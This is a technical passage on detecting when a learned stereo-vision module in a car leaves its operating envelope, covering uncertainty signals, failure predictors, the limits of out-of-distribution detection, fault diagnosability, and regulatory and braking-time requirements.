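With an ensemble, such as the one Patel and Jung used, the monitor can compute the standard deviation of the networks' outputs. Suppose five stereo networks estimate the disparity of the fence, which is really 10 pixels. If two of them give 10 pixels and three give 6.6, the standard deviation is 1.7 pixels and the monitor fires. If all five match the same wrong bar, the standard deviation is close to zero and the monitor does not fire. Such shared mistakes are quite likely because the five networks have learned from the same images. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing time as running one.

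A single network can output a probability for each possible disparity, and the variance of this distribution serves as the uncertainty. If the network assigns 50% each to 10 and 6.6 pixels, the standard deviation is again 1.7 pixels. But the network usually outputs the mean, 8.3 pixels, which corresponds to 42 metres, where there is no fence. If it assigns 99% to the wrong bar, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 pixels and the monitor probably does not raise an alarm.

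In *Probabilistic Modeling of Disparity Uncertainty for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several such signals on four data sets. They sorted the pixels by uncertainty, removed the most uncertain ones 1% at a time and tracked the average error of the rest. They repeated this with the pixels sorted by true error, the best possible order. The area between the two resulting error curves, relative to the average error, is zero for a perfect signal.

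| Signal | Area across the four data sets |
|---|---|
| Variance of one network's probabilities | 0.19–0.28 |
| The same, plus an estimate from bootstrapping, which imitates retraining on varied data | 0.16–0.27 |
| SEDNet, which learns to predict the size of its own errors | 0.13–0.17 |
| Variance plus rarity of the features in training (Cai and colleagues) | 0.11–0.12 |

The method of Cai and colleagues therefore ranks errors best, and it needs no repeated training. Their network's 95% intervals were slightly too wide, containing the true disparity for 97% to 99% of pixels. Intervals based on the variance of an ordinary network were too narrow, containing it for only 87% to 94%. But the scores cover all pixels together, and the example images still include regions with a large error and low uncertainty. If fences made up a thousandth of the pixels, a signal could miss them all and its score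 would hardly change.

Tang and colleagues built a stereo network that starts from random noise and produces a different plausible answer on each run. They ran it ten times per scene and used the standard deviation of the answers as the uncertainty. Keeping only the more certain half of the pixels reduced the average error from 0.146 to 0.008 pixels, while sorting the pixels perfectly by their actual error would have reduced it to 0.005. All the scenes were computer-generated polygons like those the network had trained on, so the result covers only familiar input.

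Computing time is a serious obstacle. One answer for an image of 128 by 128 pixels took 0.32 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with about 0.02 seconds for ordinary networks. Ten answers take 3.2 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 44 metres in that time. Repeated answers are still useful for ambiguous scenes. When two interpretations of overlapping polygons fitted the images equally well, the network's boundary maps sometimes formed two groups, one for each interpretation. A similar network might return two distinct distances for the fence instead of one average, although the experiment did not include that kind of ambiguity.

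Some designs need much less computation. *H-OmniStereo* (2026) adds a second module that estimates the uncertainty at every step, alongside the one that refines the disparity. Both modules use the same context and cost volume, however, so when a false match produces a wrong disparity, the second module may well estimate low uncertainty for it.

### Distance from the training data

Cai and colleagues' term for rarity is a form of feature distance. It estimates how densely the training data cover the features of a pixel, and the uncertainty grows with

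√(σ² / (N × p))

Here N is the number of training pixels, p is the density of training pixels with similar features, and σ² is the variance there. If similar pixels are a tenth as common, the uncertainty is about three times as large. To reduce computation, the software compares each pixel only with its nearest neighbours in the training data.

Like the Mahalanobis distance, this signal measures only how unfamiliar the input is. More training images of fences would therefore make it less likely to fire on a fence, even if the network still chose the wrong bar.

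### Learning to predict failures

Another approach is to train a second network on the failures of the first. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) did this in *Introspective Perception* for a drone that flew through a forest with a single forward-facing camera. The drone's perception system built a depth map, and its planner judged which of 78 possible five-metre paths were free of obstacles. On training flights, a stereo camera provided a reference map. The label for each image was the share of paths the drone's own system had judged correctly.

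The second network received only the raw image and the movement of pixels between images, and produced a failure score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways, up or down for three seconds to get a better view. The team trained the predictor on 50,000 images and tested it on 10,000, keeping each continuous sequence in one set so that near-identical images would not appear in both.

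When Daftry and colleagues discarded images in order of this score, the depth error of the remaining images fell further than when they used the variance computed by the depth method. For the least accurate of the three depth methods, that variance did hardly better than chance. They explain that a check for particular kinds of error cannot catch every failure, just as the variance formula for patch matching cannot reveal a false match on the fence. With the predictor, the drone flew about 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene, or 11 minutes at its speed of 1.5 metres per second.

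A score for the whole image does not show which part is unreliable. *IVOA* (2019) therefore made predictions for patches of 100 by 100 pixels. Rabiee and Biswas drove a wheeled robot for more than 1.4 kilometres, indoors and outdoors, with a stereo obstacle detector and a Kinect as the supervisory sensor. For each point on a grid in front of the robot, the software compared the two sensors' results on whether the ground was free. This gave each patch one of four labels: correctly detected obstacle, correctly detected free ground, false obstacle or missed obstacle. The software labelled about six million patches without manual work.

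The predictor evaluated each patch 20 times with different parts of the network switched off, and used variation between the results as a sign that its prediction was unreliable. After it set aside the 30% of patches with the most variation, it predicted the correct label for more than 96% of the rest, an improvement of 6 percentage points. Accuracy is averaged over the four labels, so the many easy patches of free ground do not dominate it. The repeated evaluations require considerable computation, because one camera image contains more than 1,000 overlapping patches.

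In one scene, a second stereo method found the blank wall that the robot's main obstacle detector missed. Rabiee and Biswas had trained a separate predictor for each method, and both predictions were right. This is the most direct evidence that a predictor can learn which blank walls a particular module will miss, but it is a single example. Each predictor also used only one of the two cameras, so for the fence, it could learn that patches with regular bars are risky but could not check which bar the stereo module had matched. It would probably flag correct and incorrect matches alike.

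The labels are only as accurate as the reference sensor. The Kinect projects a pattern, so it can measure a blank wall indoors and expose the stereo failure. The drone's reference was itself a stereo camera. If the drone had flown past plain walls instead of trees, the reference could have been wrong in the same places as the monitored system, and some failures would have been labelled as successes.

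### Labels from the outcome

A wrong perception output can be harmless and a small error can cause harm, so Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, labelled images by what happens to the whole system. In a flight simulator, a network called TaxiNet uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far a small aircraft is from the runway centreline, and a simple controller steers it back. The researchers computed the set of positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds. They labelled every image from this set as unsafe and trained a classifier on 240,000 images from three runways in the morning and at night.

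The test used evening images from five runways, two of them new to the classifier. The researchers calibrated the threshold so that the classifier should detect 99.5% of unsafe images, but that guarantee covers only images like those in the calibration set.

| Average over five runways | Usual threshold of 0.5 | Calibrated threshold | Recalibrated with test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images detected | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
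| All images classified correctly | 94.3% | 89.8% | 87.3% |

Results differed widely between runways, which the averages do not show. At San Francisco, which was new to the classifier, the calibrated threshold detected 99.9% of the unsafe images, but more than a quarter of all images triggered false alarms. The test images cover all positions evenly, including ones that an aircraft rarely reaches, so the false alarm rate on a normal taxi run could be different.

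As a baseline, Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet and classified an image as unsafe if their estimates differed too much. In some positions the five versions agreed on a wrong estimate, and the aircraft left the runway without an alarm. In others they disagreed and raised a false alarm, although the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. The results are maps of the positions where the ensemble fails, without a detection rate to show how often it does. A method that measures how unusual an image is for the trained network did better than the ensemble but also missed many unsafe positions.

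Ensembles can still be useful. Rahman and colleagues cite a comparison by Henne and colleagues in which ensembles performed strongly at image classification. The task there was to predict a wrong output, whereas in the taxiing study it was to predict whether the aircraft would leave the runway. In one morning scene, TaxiNet mistook a clearly visible marking at the side for the centreline and steered off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see and the aircraft stayed on the runway, yet an image-quality monitor would have rated the morning image higher.

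The classifier slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles per second, which was still fast enough. Slowing the aircraft slightly at each alarm cut the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. Most of the classifier's errors were at the edge of the unsafe set, where a safe and an unsafe image can look almost identical. It also did poorly on yellow lines that caused TaxiNet to make errors, because no training runway had any. A failure predictor can therefore miss failures in conditions absent from its training data. All of these results come from a simulator.

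Work on learned failure prediction has since spread to other tasks. *InFeR* (2025) addresses failures in learned visual navigation, and *ReAP* (2026) moves from recognising failures in images to predicting the risk of a robot's next action. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) assesses general models that process images and text. Predicting the risk of a particular action is attractive for a stereo module, because a wrong distance to a wall beside the lane matters only if the car is about to steer towards it.

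### The blank wall and the fence

The table applies each signal to a learned stereo module. Except for the blank wall in *IVOA*, the entries are inferred from how the signals work rather than from measurements.

| Signal | Blank wall | Fence of identical bars |
|---|---|---|
| Texture limit | Fires | Silent, because the bars have strong gradients |
| Best-to-second-best ratio | Usually fires, less reliably with small patches | Fires if the search covers several bars |
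| Left-right check | Often silent, because both passes fill in the same surface | Silent if both passes match the same wrong pair |
| Ensemble | Silent if all members have learned to expect a flat wall | Fires only if members choose different bars |
| Feature distance | Silent if such walls were common in training | Silent if such fences were common in training |
| Failure predictor | Fires if its training included failures on similar walls | May fire, but for correct matches as well |
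| Event-camera correlation | Unreliable, because there are hardly any events | Silent |

Texture and ambiguity take the least computation to measure and cover both surfaces, while signals that depend on learned networks may miss either one. It therefore seems best to use texture and ambiguity to detect an exit and to add learned signals for conditions that the limits do not describe. Daftry and colleagues likewise recommend combining their predictor with the perception system's own confidence where there is enough computing time. Each added signal increases false alarms, so developers should keep one only if it detects exits that the others miss.

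### How to score a monitor

AUROC, the usual score for separating good from bad outputs, averages over all possible thresholds, but a car uses only one. Patel and Jung's results already showed that AUROC can rise while a threshold fails. A useful monitor, A, and a useless one, B, can also have the same AUROC. Monitor A ranks 60% of exits above every normal image but cannot distinguish the other 40% from normal images. Monitor B ranks every exit among the most suspicious 40% of images but cannot separate exits from normal images within that group.

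| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exits detected if 0.1% of normal images may raise an alarm | 60% | 0.25% |

A monitor for a car needs four other figures, all measured at the threshold that the car will use.

**Missed exits** are the share of separate exits for which no alarm sounds in time. Counting images instead can mislead, because the count doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A monitor that detects 90% of images outside the envelope might miss a few images of every wall, which is harmless, or miss every image of one wall in ten and raise no alarm for those walls.

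The number of **false alarms per hour** helps show whether the car remains usable. At 30 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 108 wrongly flagged images an hour. If these come in runs of about ten, and each run counts as one alarm, the monitor raises about 11 false alarms an hour. If the car leaves the envelope once an hour and the monitor detects 95% of exits, about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

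**Warning time** runs from the alarm to the moment when the car must act. Suppose the ratio test first fires 50 metres from the fence, and the car must start braking at 40 metres. At 50 kilometres an hour, the warning time is 0.7 seconds. Waiting for ten flagged images in a row could suppress brief false alarms, but it would use up nearly half of that time.

**Retention** is needed in the monitor's target, as in the module's own, because a monitor that rejects everything would miss no exits. For example, Tang and colleagues' very low error applies to only half of the pixels, and a braking function also needs distances for the rest.

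Designers must also decide whether a monitor has to identify the cause of an error. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tests a system that chooses between two explanations for a deceptive surface, such as a screen showing a video, or abstains. When a screen filled the whole frame, only 2.5% of the system's decisions were correct. Yet its median error in locating the surface was 7.6%, almost the same as the depth network's 7.5%. The distance error matters more for braking, but an engineer repairing the module also needs to know the cause.

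False alarms are much easier to measure than missed exits, because normal driving is plentiful. If false alarms occur independently, 3.7 hours of normal driving without one are enough to show with 97.5% confidence that the rate is below one an hour. To show with the same confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of exits, a team needs 72 separate exits without a miss for walls and another 72 for fences.

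## When can a module not detect its own exit?

Training on more data can improve many monitors, but it cannot help when the camera records the same thing inside and outside the envelope. Developers need to know which case they face, because the second requires another sensor or a restriction on where the car drives.

### Two scenes with the same images

Let x stand for everything a monitor receives, such as the two images of a stereo pair and any earlier images it keeps. Suppose scenes A and B both produce x, and the module's distance is right in A but badly wrong in B. A short proof shows that no monitor can handle both:

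1. A monitor is a function m that turns its input into "alarm" or "no alarm".
2. Scenes A and B supply the same input x, so m(x) is the same in both.
3. If m(x) is "alarm", the monitor raises a false alarm in A. If it is "no alarm", the monitor misses the failure in B.

Randomizing the decision doesn't help. A monitor that raises an alarm on x with probability q has a false-alarm rate of q in A and a miss rate of 1 − q in B, so the two rates add up to 1. If B makes up a share w of the scenes that produce x, the monitor's error rate on those scenes is at least the smaller of w and 1 − w.

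Real recordings never match pixel for pixel, because of noise, but a similar limit applies to scenes that are merely hard to distinguish. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any set of images. It is 0 if both scenes produce the same images equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same image. Then

detection rate in B − false-alarm rate in A ≤ V

With V = 0.1, a monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of cases can detect at most 11% of the failures.

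The fence of identical bars can produce exactly the same stereo images as a larger, more distant fence if the field of view is so narrow that bars fill the whole image. At 35 metres, the fence has a disparity of 10 pixels and its bars repeat every 3.43 pixels. A second fence, 53.3 metres away and 1.52 times as large in every dimension, also repeats every 3.43 pixels but has a disparity of 6.57 pixels. If its bars fall on the same pixels of the left image, the right images match too, because the two disparities differ by exactly one repeat. A wider view that included an end post would distinguish the fences, since the post would shift by 10 pixels in one case and by 6.57 in the other.

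The module can still detect that its evidence is ambiguous, because both fences fail the example envelope's ambiguity limit. However, the monitor then also rejects a distance that may have been right. When developers state limits as image measurements, the module can always detect an exit from them in this way.

The polished lorry door is different, because none of the envelope's measurements covers mirror-like surfaces. If the door fills the view, a monitor that raised an alarm for this image would also raise one for every real car that looks like the reflected one. The mirror reverses the lettering on the number plate, but at the mirror image's distance of 40 metres, a character 5 centimetres wide covers only about one pixel. A much longer lens would resolve the reversed lettering, and detection would then depend on whether the monitor had learned to use it.

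### Evidence the monitor never learned to use

Rabiee and Biswas's failure predictor shows how training can make up for a missing signal. It correctly predicted that reflections on a wet floor would make the stereo detector report obstacles. When Rabiee and Biswas grouped the predicted failures, the main causes were dark edges at the foot of walls, and reflections or glare. All of these are visible in a single image, but the predictor learned to associate them with failures only because a depth sensor had supplied the labels. Robots that use the trained predictor do not need that sensor for these failures. They would need one to tell the two fences apart, because no set of labels could train the predictor to do so.

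A monitor that reads the network's features instead of the image can also lack evidence that is present in the image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Dogs and cats are visibly different, but training did not require the network to learn the difference. The Mahalanobis distance between features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

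Li and colleagues also propose a test for this kind of loss. They train a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas an ordinary monitor has no unfamiliar images to train on. If even this classifier cannot separate the two groups, the features probably do not contain the difference. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find a pattern that a linear one misses. Developers could run the same test on a stereo network by using labelled failures to train one classifier on the network's features and another on the raw images. If only the second classifier succeeds, the monitor should use the raw images as input.

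### When is out-of-distribution detection learnable?

Developers rarely have labelled examples of the conditions they failed to foresee. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection therefore learns from familiar inputs alone and has to recognise everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this can work. Each problem in their theory is a pair of distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs that appear only in use. For a share α of unfamiliar inputs, a classifier's error is

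R(α) = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. A family of such pairs is learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the lowest error its classifiers can reach as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family. Because nobody knows α in advance, this has to work for every α. A necessary condition follows:

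lowest R(α) = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

In words, one classifier must be able to do as well on both kinds of input together as the best specialist does on each.

The two fences violate this condition if the first is familiar and the second is not. A classifier that accepts their shared image has R_in = 0 and R_out = 1, and one that rejects it has the reverse. Either error alone can be zero, so the right side of the equation is zero. The left side is the smaller of α and 1 − α, which is also the lower limit in the identical-image proof. Fang and colleagues prove the following results:

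| Family of problems | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| Every possible pair of distributions | No, unless all available classifiers divide familiar from unfamiliar inputs in the same way |
| Includes a pair that overlaps, although zero error is possible on each side alone | No |
| All pairs without overlap, with classifiers of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs and could reject any given one | No |
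| All pairs without overlap, with fully connected neural networks | Only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| A finite number of familiar distributions | Only if one classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on both sides, whatever the unfamiliar distribution |

In the last two rows, the condition is also sufficient. "Limited complexity" means that the classifiers have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can divide in every possible way.

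The fourth row does not solve the problem in practice, even though digital images are finite in number. A learner could accept only the images it has seen, but it would then reject most familiar scenes until it had seen nearly every image they can produce, which no training set can achieve. Changing the measure of success to AUROC does not help much, because Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

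More optimistic results need stronger assumptions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) does not require a single rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Even then, the absence of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Detection is learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, because a learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example. It is also learnable without overlap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, a single rate is possible again. These results give some hope of detecting snow or a broken lens, which change the image a great deal. They do not apply to the second fence, because the distance between its image and that of the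 first is zero.

### Do such detectors answer the wrong question?

All these theorems are about recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a runtime monitor should recognise wrong outputs instead. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model's output is correct, and calls everything else out-of-model-scope. The scope is specific to one network, so it changes when developers retrain that network.

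In one example, a network that classifies small images has an accuracy of 93.7% on the original images, which falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increases in three steps. It is unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose a team counts images as OOD from the first step and tests a perfect OOD monitor on 100 original and 100 slightly brightened images. The network makes 25.9 errors on average. The monitor gets a perfect OOD score by rejecting all the brightened images and none of the originals, but it catches 19.6 of the errors, or 76%, and rejects 46% of the correct answers.

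Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of data set and network. They report that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by OOD performance does not identify the best one for detecting errors. They also found that developers get better monitors if they first remove the training images that the network misclassifies. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a later paper on landing aircraft by camera, also treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for error detection, though developers can reuse many of the same detectors.

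Li and colleagues go further and argue that feature distances and classifier uncertainty are the wrong quantities for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A feature distance measures how unusual the features are, and a classifier's uncertainty measures whether one known label is clearly more likely than the others. Neither gives the probability that the input comes from outside the training distribution. Across 14 networks, uncertainty-based methods accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. On images of striped textures, they did about as well as chance.

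The paper then examines the usual remedies:

- **Combining features and uncertainty** helped on some data sets but gave no consistent advantage, because both come from the same network.
- **Training on examples of unfamiliar images** improved detection on most benchmarks, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.
- **An extra class for "anything else"** worked for bottles and cans after training with cups, but not for hamsters.
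- **Ensembles and related methods** measure doubt about which network fits the data. This doubt shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.
- **Larger networks** learned more of the relevant differences, but even the largest left more than 5% of the error that no detector using its features could remove.

Modelling the familiar data directly also has a flaw, because a more accurate model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar values have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2. A detector that flags values with a low probability under the exact model of the familiar data reaches an AUROC of 0.855. A deliberately wrong model with its mean far to the left reaches 0.921, because it treats larger values as less likely and the unfamiliar values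 tend to be larger.

In defence of OOD detection, Garov and Chaudhuri call its benchmark record reasonable and suggest that real data may have helpful properties that the pessimistic theorems leave out. In their view, detection "may not be as impossible in theory as previously thought". Li and colleagues themselves accept that training on many more classes generally helps. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and error coincide in the important case where a classifier has no label for an object, since any label it gives is wrong.

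That last reply is weaker for stereo, because matching can measure the distance to an object absent from the training images. A better defence is that developers can score error detection only on recordings with known answers, which omit conditions nobody foresaw. An alarm for unfamiliar images may catch some of these conditions. Guérin and colleagues still have the stronger case about how to judge a monitor, since a wrong distance, not an unusual image, makes a car brake too late.

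*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that discards an output if the network's internal representation of the image lacks the features the final calculation relies on. This could catch a confident wrong answer on a normal-looking image, but not the second fence, because identical images produce identical features.

### Why two detectors are rarely a hundred times better than one

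Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of exits. If their misses are independent, both miss the same exit in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of cases. If their misses have a correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p), with p = 0.01

| Correlation between misses | Exits that both miss | Per 100,000 exits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 505 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

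If two detectors each miss 1% of exits, even a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes joint misses about eleven times as frequent as they would be if the detectors were independent. The second detector then misses about 11% of the exits that the first one missed, instead of 1%. A team also can't easily verify independence by testing. To show with 97.5% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.01%, it would need about 36,900 separate exits without a joint miss.

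Engineers call a condition that defeats several parts at once a common cause. For a monitor, it usually lies in something that the monitor shares with the module:

| Shared part | How both fail together | What removes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Both receive the mirror image in the lorry door | A different kind of sensor |
| Features | The network's features are the same for a dog and a cat | A monitor that reads the image directly |
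| Training data | Both have learned that blank walls are flat | Different data, or a matcher that needs no training |

Comparing two modules is only a partial safeguard. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes two classifiers that learned from similar data and give an object the same wrong label, so a test that compares their outputs misses the error. The small separate matcher recommended for the example envelope avoids shared features and training data but still uses the same camera.

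### What outside information adds

A second source helps if it gives different readings in the two scenes that look alike to the module. Radar, for example, would measure 35 metres for one fence and 53 for the other. A second camera at a different spacing would also distinguish them.

The car's motion can distinguish the near fence from the far one without another sensor. If the car drives 5 metres towards the fence, which takes 0.36 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, the spacing of the bars in the image grows by 17% for the near fence and by 10% for the far one. The car has to know how far it has moved, but it does not have to match any particular bar. Motion does not help with the lorry door, because the mirror image grows just as a real oncoming car would.

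When a drone moving over identical paving slabs seems to be hovering, an inertial sensor provides the missing evidence of motion because it measures the acceleration that brought the drone up to speed. A map can show that a fence stands at a certain spot if the vehicle knows its own position and nobody has moved the fence.

Rahman and colleagues describe a system that looks for objects a detector has missed. It transfers each detection from one camera's image to the other and checks whether the detector found the object there too. It also tracks objects from image to image and treats a gap in the track as a likely miss. But both cameras' images go through the same detector, so if it misses an unusual trailer in every image, the system has no inconsistency to detect. Another system in their survey avoids this weakness by comparing the road area marked by a network with road edges located from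 lidar points.

### How many modules can identify a fault?

When two sources disagree, the car knows that something is wrong but not which one to believe. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply a theory from the 1960s about computers that test one another. They draw each module as a point and each test as an arrow from the module that tests to the one it tests. Working modules give correct verdicts, while faulty ones may give any verdict. A system of n modules is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as no more than t are faulty. This is the case if and only if:

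1. n is at least 2t + 1.
2. At least t other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

For example, a car might have a camera, a radar and a lidar that all measure the distance to the fence and compare their results in pairs, so n = 3. For t = 1, the first condition requires three modules, which the car has. The second requires at least one tester for each module, and each has two. In the third, p can only be 0, so each module has to test at least one other, which it does. The system is therefore 1-diagnosable. It is not 2-diagnosable, because that would take five modules.

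Suppose the true distance is 35 metres and a faulty module is far enough off to disagree with any correct one:

| Faulty modules | Camera and radar | Camera and lidar | Radar and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Radar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Lidar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Radar and lidar, with the same wrong distance | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

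If the camera gives 53 metres and the others 35, the results match the second row, and the car can discard the camera's distance. But the last row has the same pattern, so this conclusion holds only if at most one module is faulty. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* proves that, in general, faults can be identified only if different sets of faults, up to the permitted number, never produce the same test results. The reasoning is the same as in the identical-image argument, with test results in place of images.

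The number of faults a system can identify also depends on which modules test which. In an example from Antonante and colleagues, five modules form a ring and each tests only the next. Five modules are enough for two faults under the first condition, but each module has only one tester, so the system can identify only one fault. Common causes are a more serious problem. Three networks that use the same camera count as three modules, but the lorry door makes all three wrong at once. They then agree on 40 metres, and the results match the first row. An engineer who claims that a system is 1-diagnosable therefore also has to show that no likely condition affects two modules together.

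### Which exits need more than the module?

| Exit | What the module can do alone | What else the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall, or an image that is too dark or too bright | Detect it from image measurements | Another source for the distance |
| Fence with several bars within the search | Detect the ambiguity, but not always resolve it | Motion, a second spacing or radar |
| Unfamiliar scene with visible signs of trouble | Detect it if the monitor has learned from similar failures | A reference sensor during training |
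| Polished lorry door | Nothing reliable | Radar or lidar while driving |
| Conditions that disable the camera and its backup together | Possibly detect them, but with no valid distance to fall back on | A restriction on where or when the function operates |

Restricting a module's use is often easier to justify than relying on an advanced detector of unsuitable conditions. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, a 2022 paper on learned components, finds no reasonable way to give an absolute detection rate for such detectors, because no data set represents everything outside the intended use. Developers can measure a detector's false alarms and compare it with other detectors, but they cannot establish what share of exits it will catch.

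A check of the car's location does allow such a figure. In the paper's example, half of all uses outside the intended scope happen because the vehicle has left Germany, and the check recognises this in 99% of cases. It therefore detects at least 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of all uses outside the scope. Detecting the rest requires other measures. A location check could also exclude tunnels lined with polished panels, but it could not exclude polished lorries, because they move around.

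## What must happen after an exit, and what happened when it was missed?

Once a monitor reports an exit, the car needs a response that works without the unreliable perception output, and enough distance to carry it out. In crashes that US regulators are investigating, Tesla's cars apparently detected poor visibility too late or not at all. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity detected that it could hardly track the ground, but landing safely depended on the measurement it had lost.

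### Responses in ISO 21448

ISO (2019), which the 2022 standard replaced, describes the three options in clause 8 (changing the system, restricting the function and handing over authority) in more detail and gives some examples.

Changes to the system include moving a sensor, adding one of a different type, or making the car recognise that it is leaving its ODD. ISO describes the last of these as recognising "a known unsupported environmental condition" and then switching to other sensors or to a warning and reduced operation. This measure is considerably limited because the car can only look for "known" conditions, meaning those already on the developers' list.

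The restrictions depend on which sensors still work. If the afternoon sun blinds the camera, the car keeps using radar and its other sensors, but with less authority to intervene. If a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the car prompts the driver to take over. When the example stereo module faces a white trailer, only the camera has failed, so the first response fits better.

A handover counts as a measure only if the driver can manage the transition and it adds no risk. The 2019 edition also includes a pre-release check of whether the function can reach a minimal risk condition using only the driver actions that the developers specified, taking foreseeable misuse into account. This check is demanding for Level 2 systems because the 2022 edition gives a driver falling asleep as an example of misuse, and a plan that relies on the driver taking over does not cover that case.

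### What regulators require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. The manufacturer declares the types of situation in which the car will ask the driver to take over, and the car must recognise all of them. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must ask early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. It must ask as soon as it detects bad weather, which counts as an unplanned event. The regulation also requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as slowing the car or preventing activation.

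EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles, which cannot rely on a driver. The vehicle has to recognise the conditions of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when one no longer holds, and anticipate exits. The manufacturer sets the ODD boundaries as measurable limits on conditions that include rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings. At a boundary, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

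The newest UN work is a general regulation for automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle forum scheduled for a vote in June 2026. It builds on 2024 guidelines that set much the same duties: to recognise the ODD's conditions, respond when they end and anticipate foreseeable exits. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, applies to Level 2 systems and covers the limits of driver assistance and informing the driver about them.

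All of these rules concern the vehicle's domain. A plain wall beside a motorway breaches none of the EU's listed conditions, so a car could comply and still have no check for texture. The duty to send the driver a request "upon detection" also depends on the detector, so it does not arise if the car fails to recognise fog. The United States does not apply the UN regulations or approve vehicles before sale, so its regulator mostly deals with such weaknesses after crashes.

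### The time budget

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary vehicle. Detection and brakes together take 0.5 seconds, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². It needs

30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

If a driver needs 4 seconds to take over first, the car travels another 120 metres without slowing down, which raises the total to 210 metres. The next table shows the effect of different warning times, measured back from the moment the car would hit the obstacle without braking.

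| Warning time | Impact speed if the car brakes itself | Impact speed if the driver must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 2 s | 19 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 3 s | Stops just in time | 30 m/s |
| 5 s | Stops | 27 m/s |
| 7 s | Stops | Stops just in time |

An alert in the last four and a half seconds makes no difference for this driver. A test should therefore count such an alert as a missed exit, even if the log shows that the monitor fired before the crash. The four seconds is an assumed time for a driver who must first look up and understand the scene. An attentive driver might need only 1.5 seconds, which gives 135 metres, but the alert must still come four and a half seconds ahead.

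Regulation 157 allows much more time. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins its minimal risk manoeuvre, and it normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 30 m/s, it travels 300 metres during the wait and another 112.5 metres while braking, or about 410 metres in total. No camera reliably detects a plain trailer at that distance, so the handover procedure suits exits that the car can predict, such as a tunnel marked on a map. If an obstacle appears at 100 metres, the car has to brake without waiting for the driver.

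The same holds for the stereo module at 50 kilometres an hour. The car needs 40 metres to stop in the worst case, and a four-second takeover would add 56, for a total of 96 metres. The module's envelope ends at 50 metres. Under the example envelope, the car therefore slows down until radar shows a clear lane, without waiting for the driver.

In fog, the car can keep within its budget by adjusting its speed to the distance it can see.

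| Visible distance | Highest speed if the car brakes itself | Highest speed if the driver must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 61 km/h |

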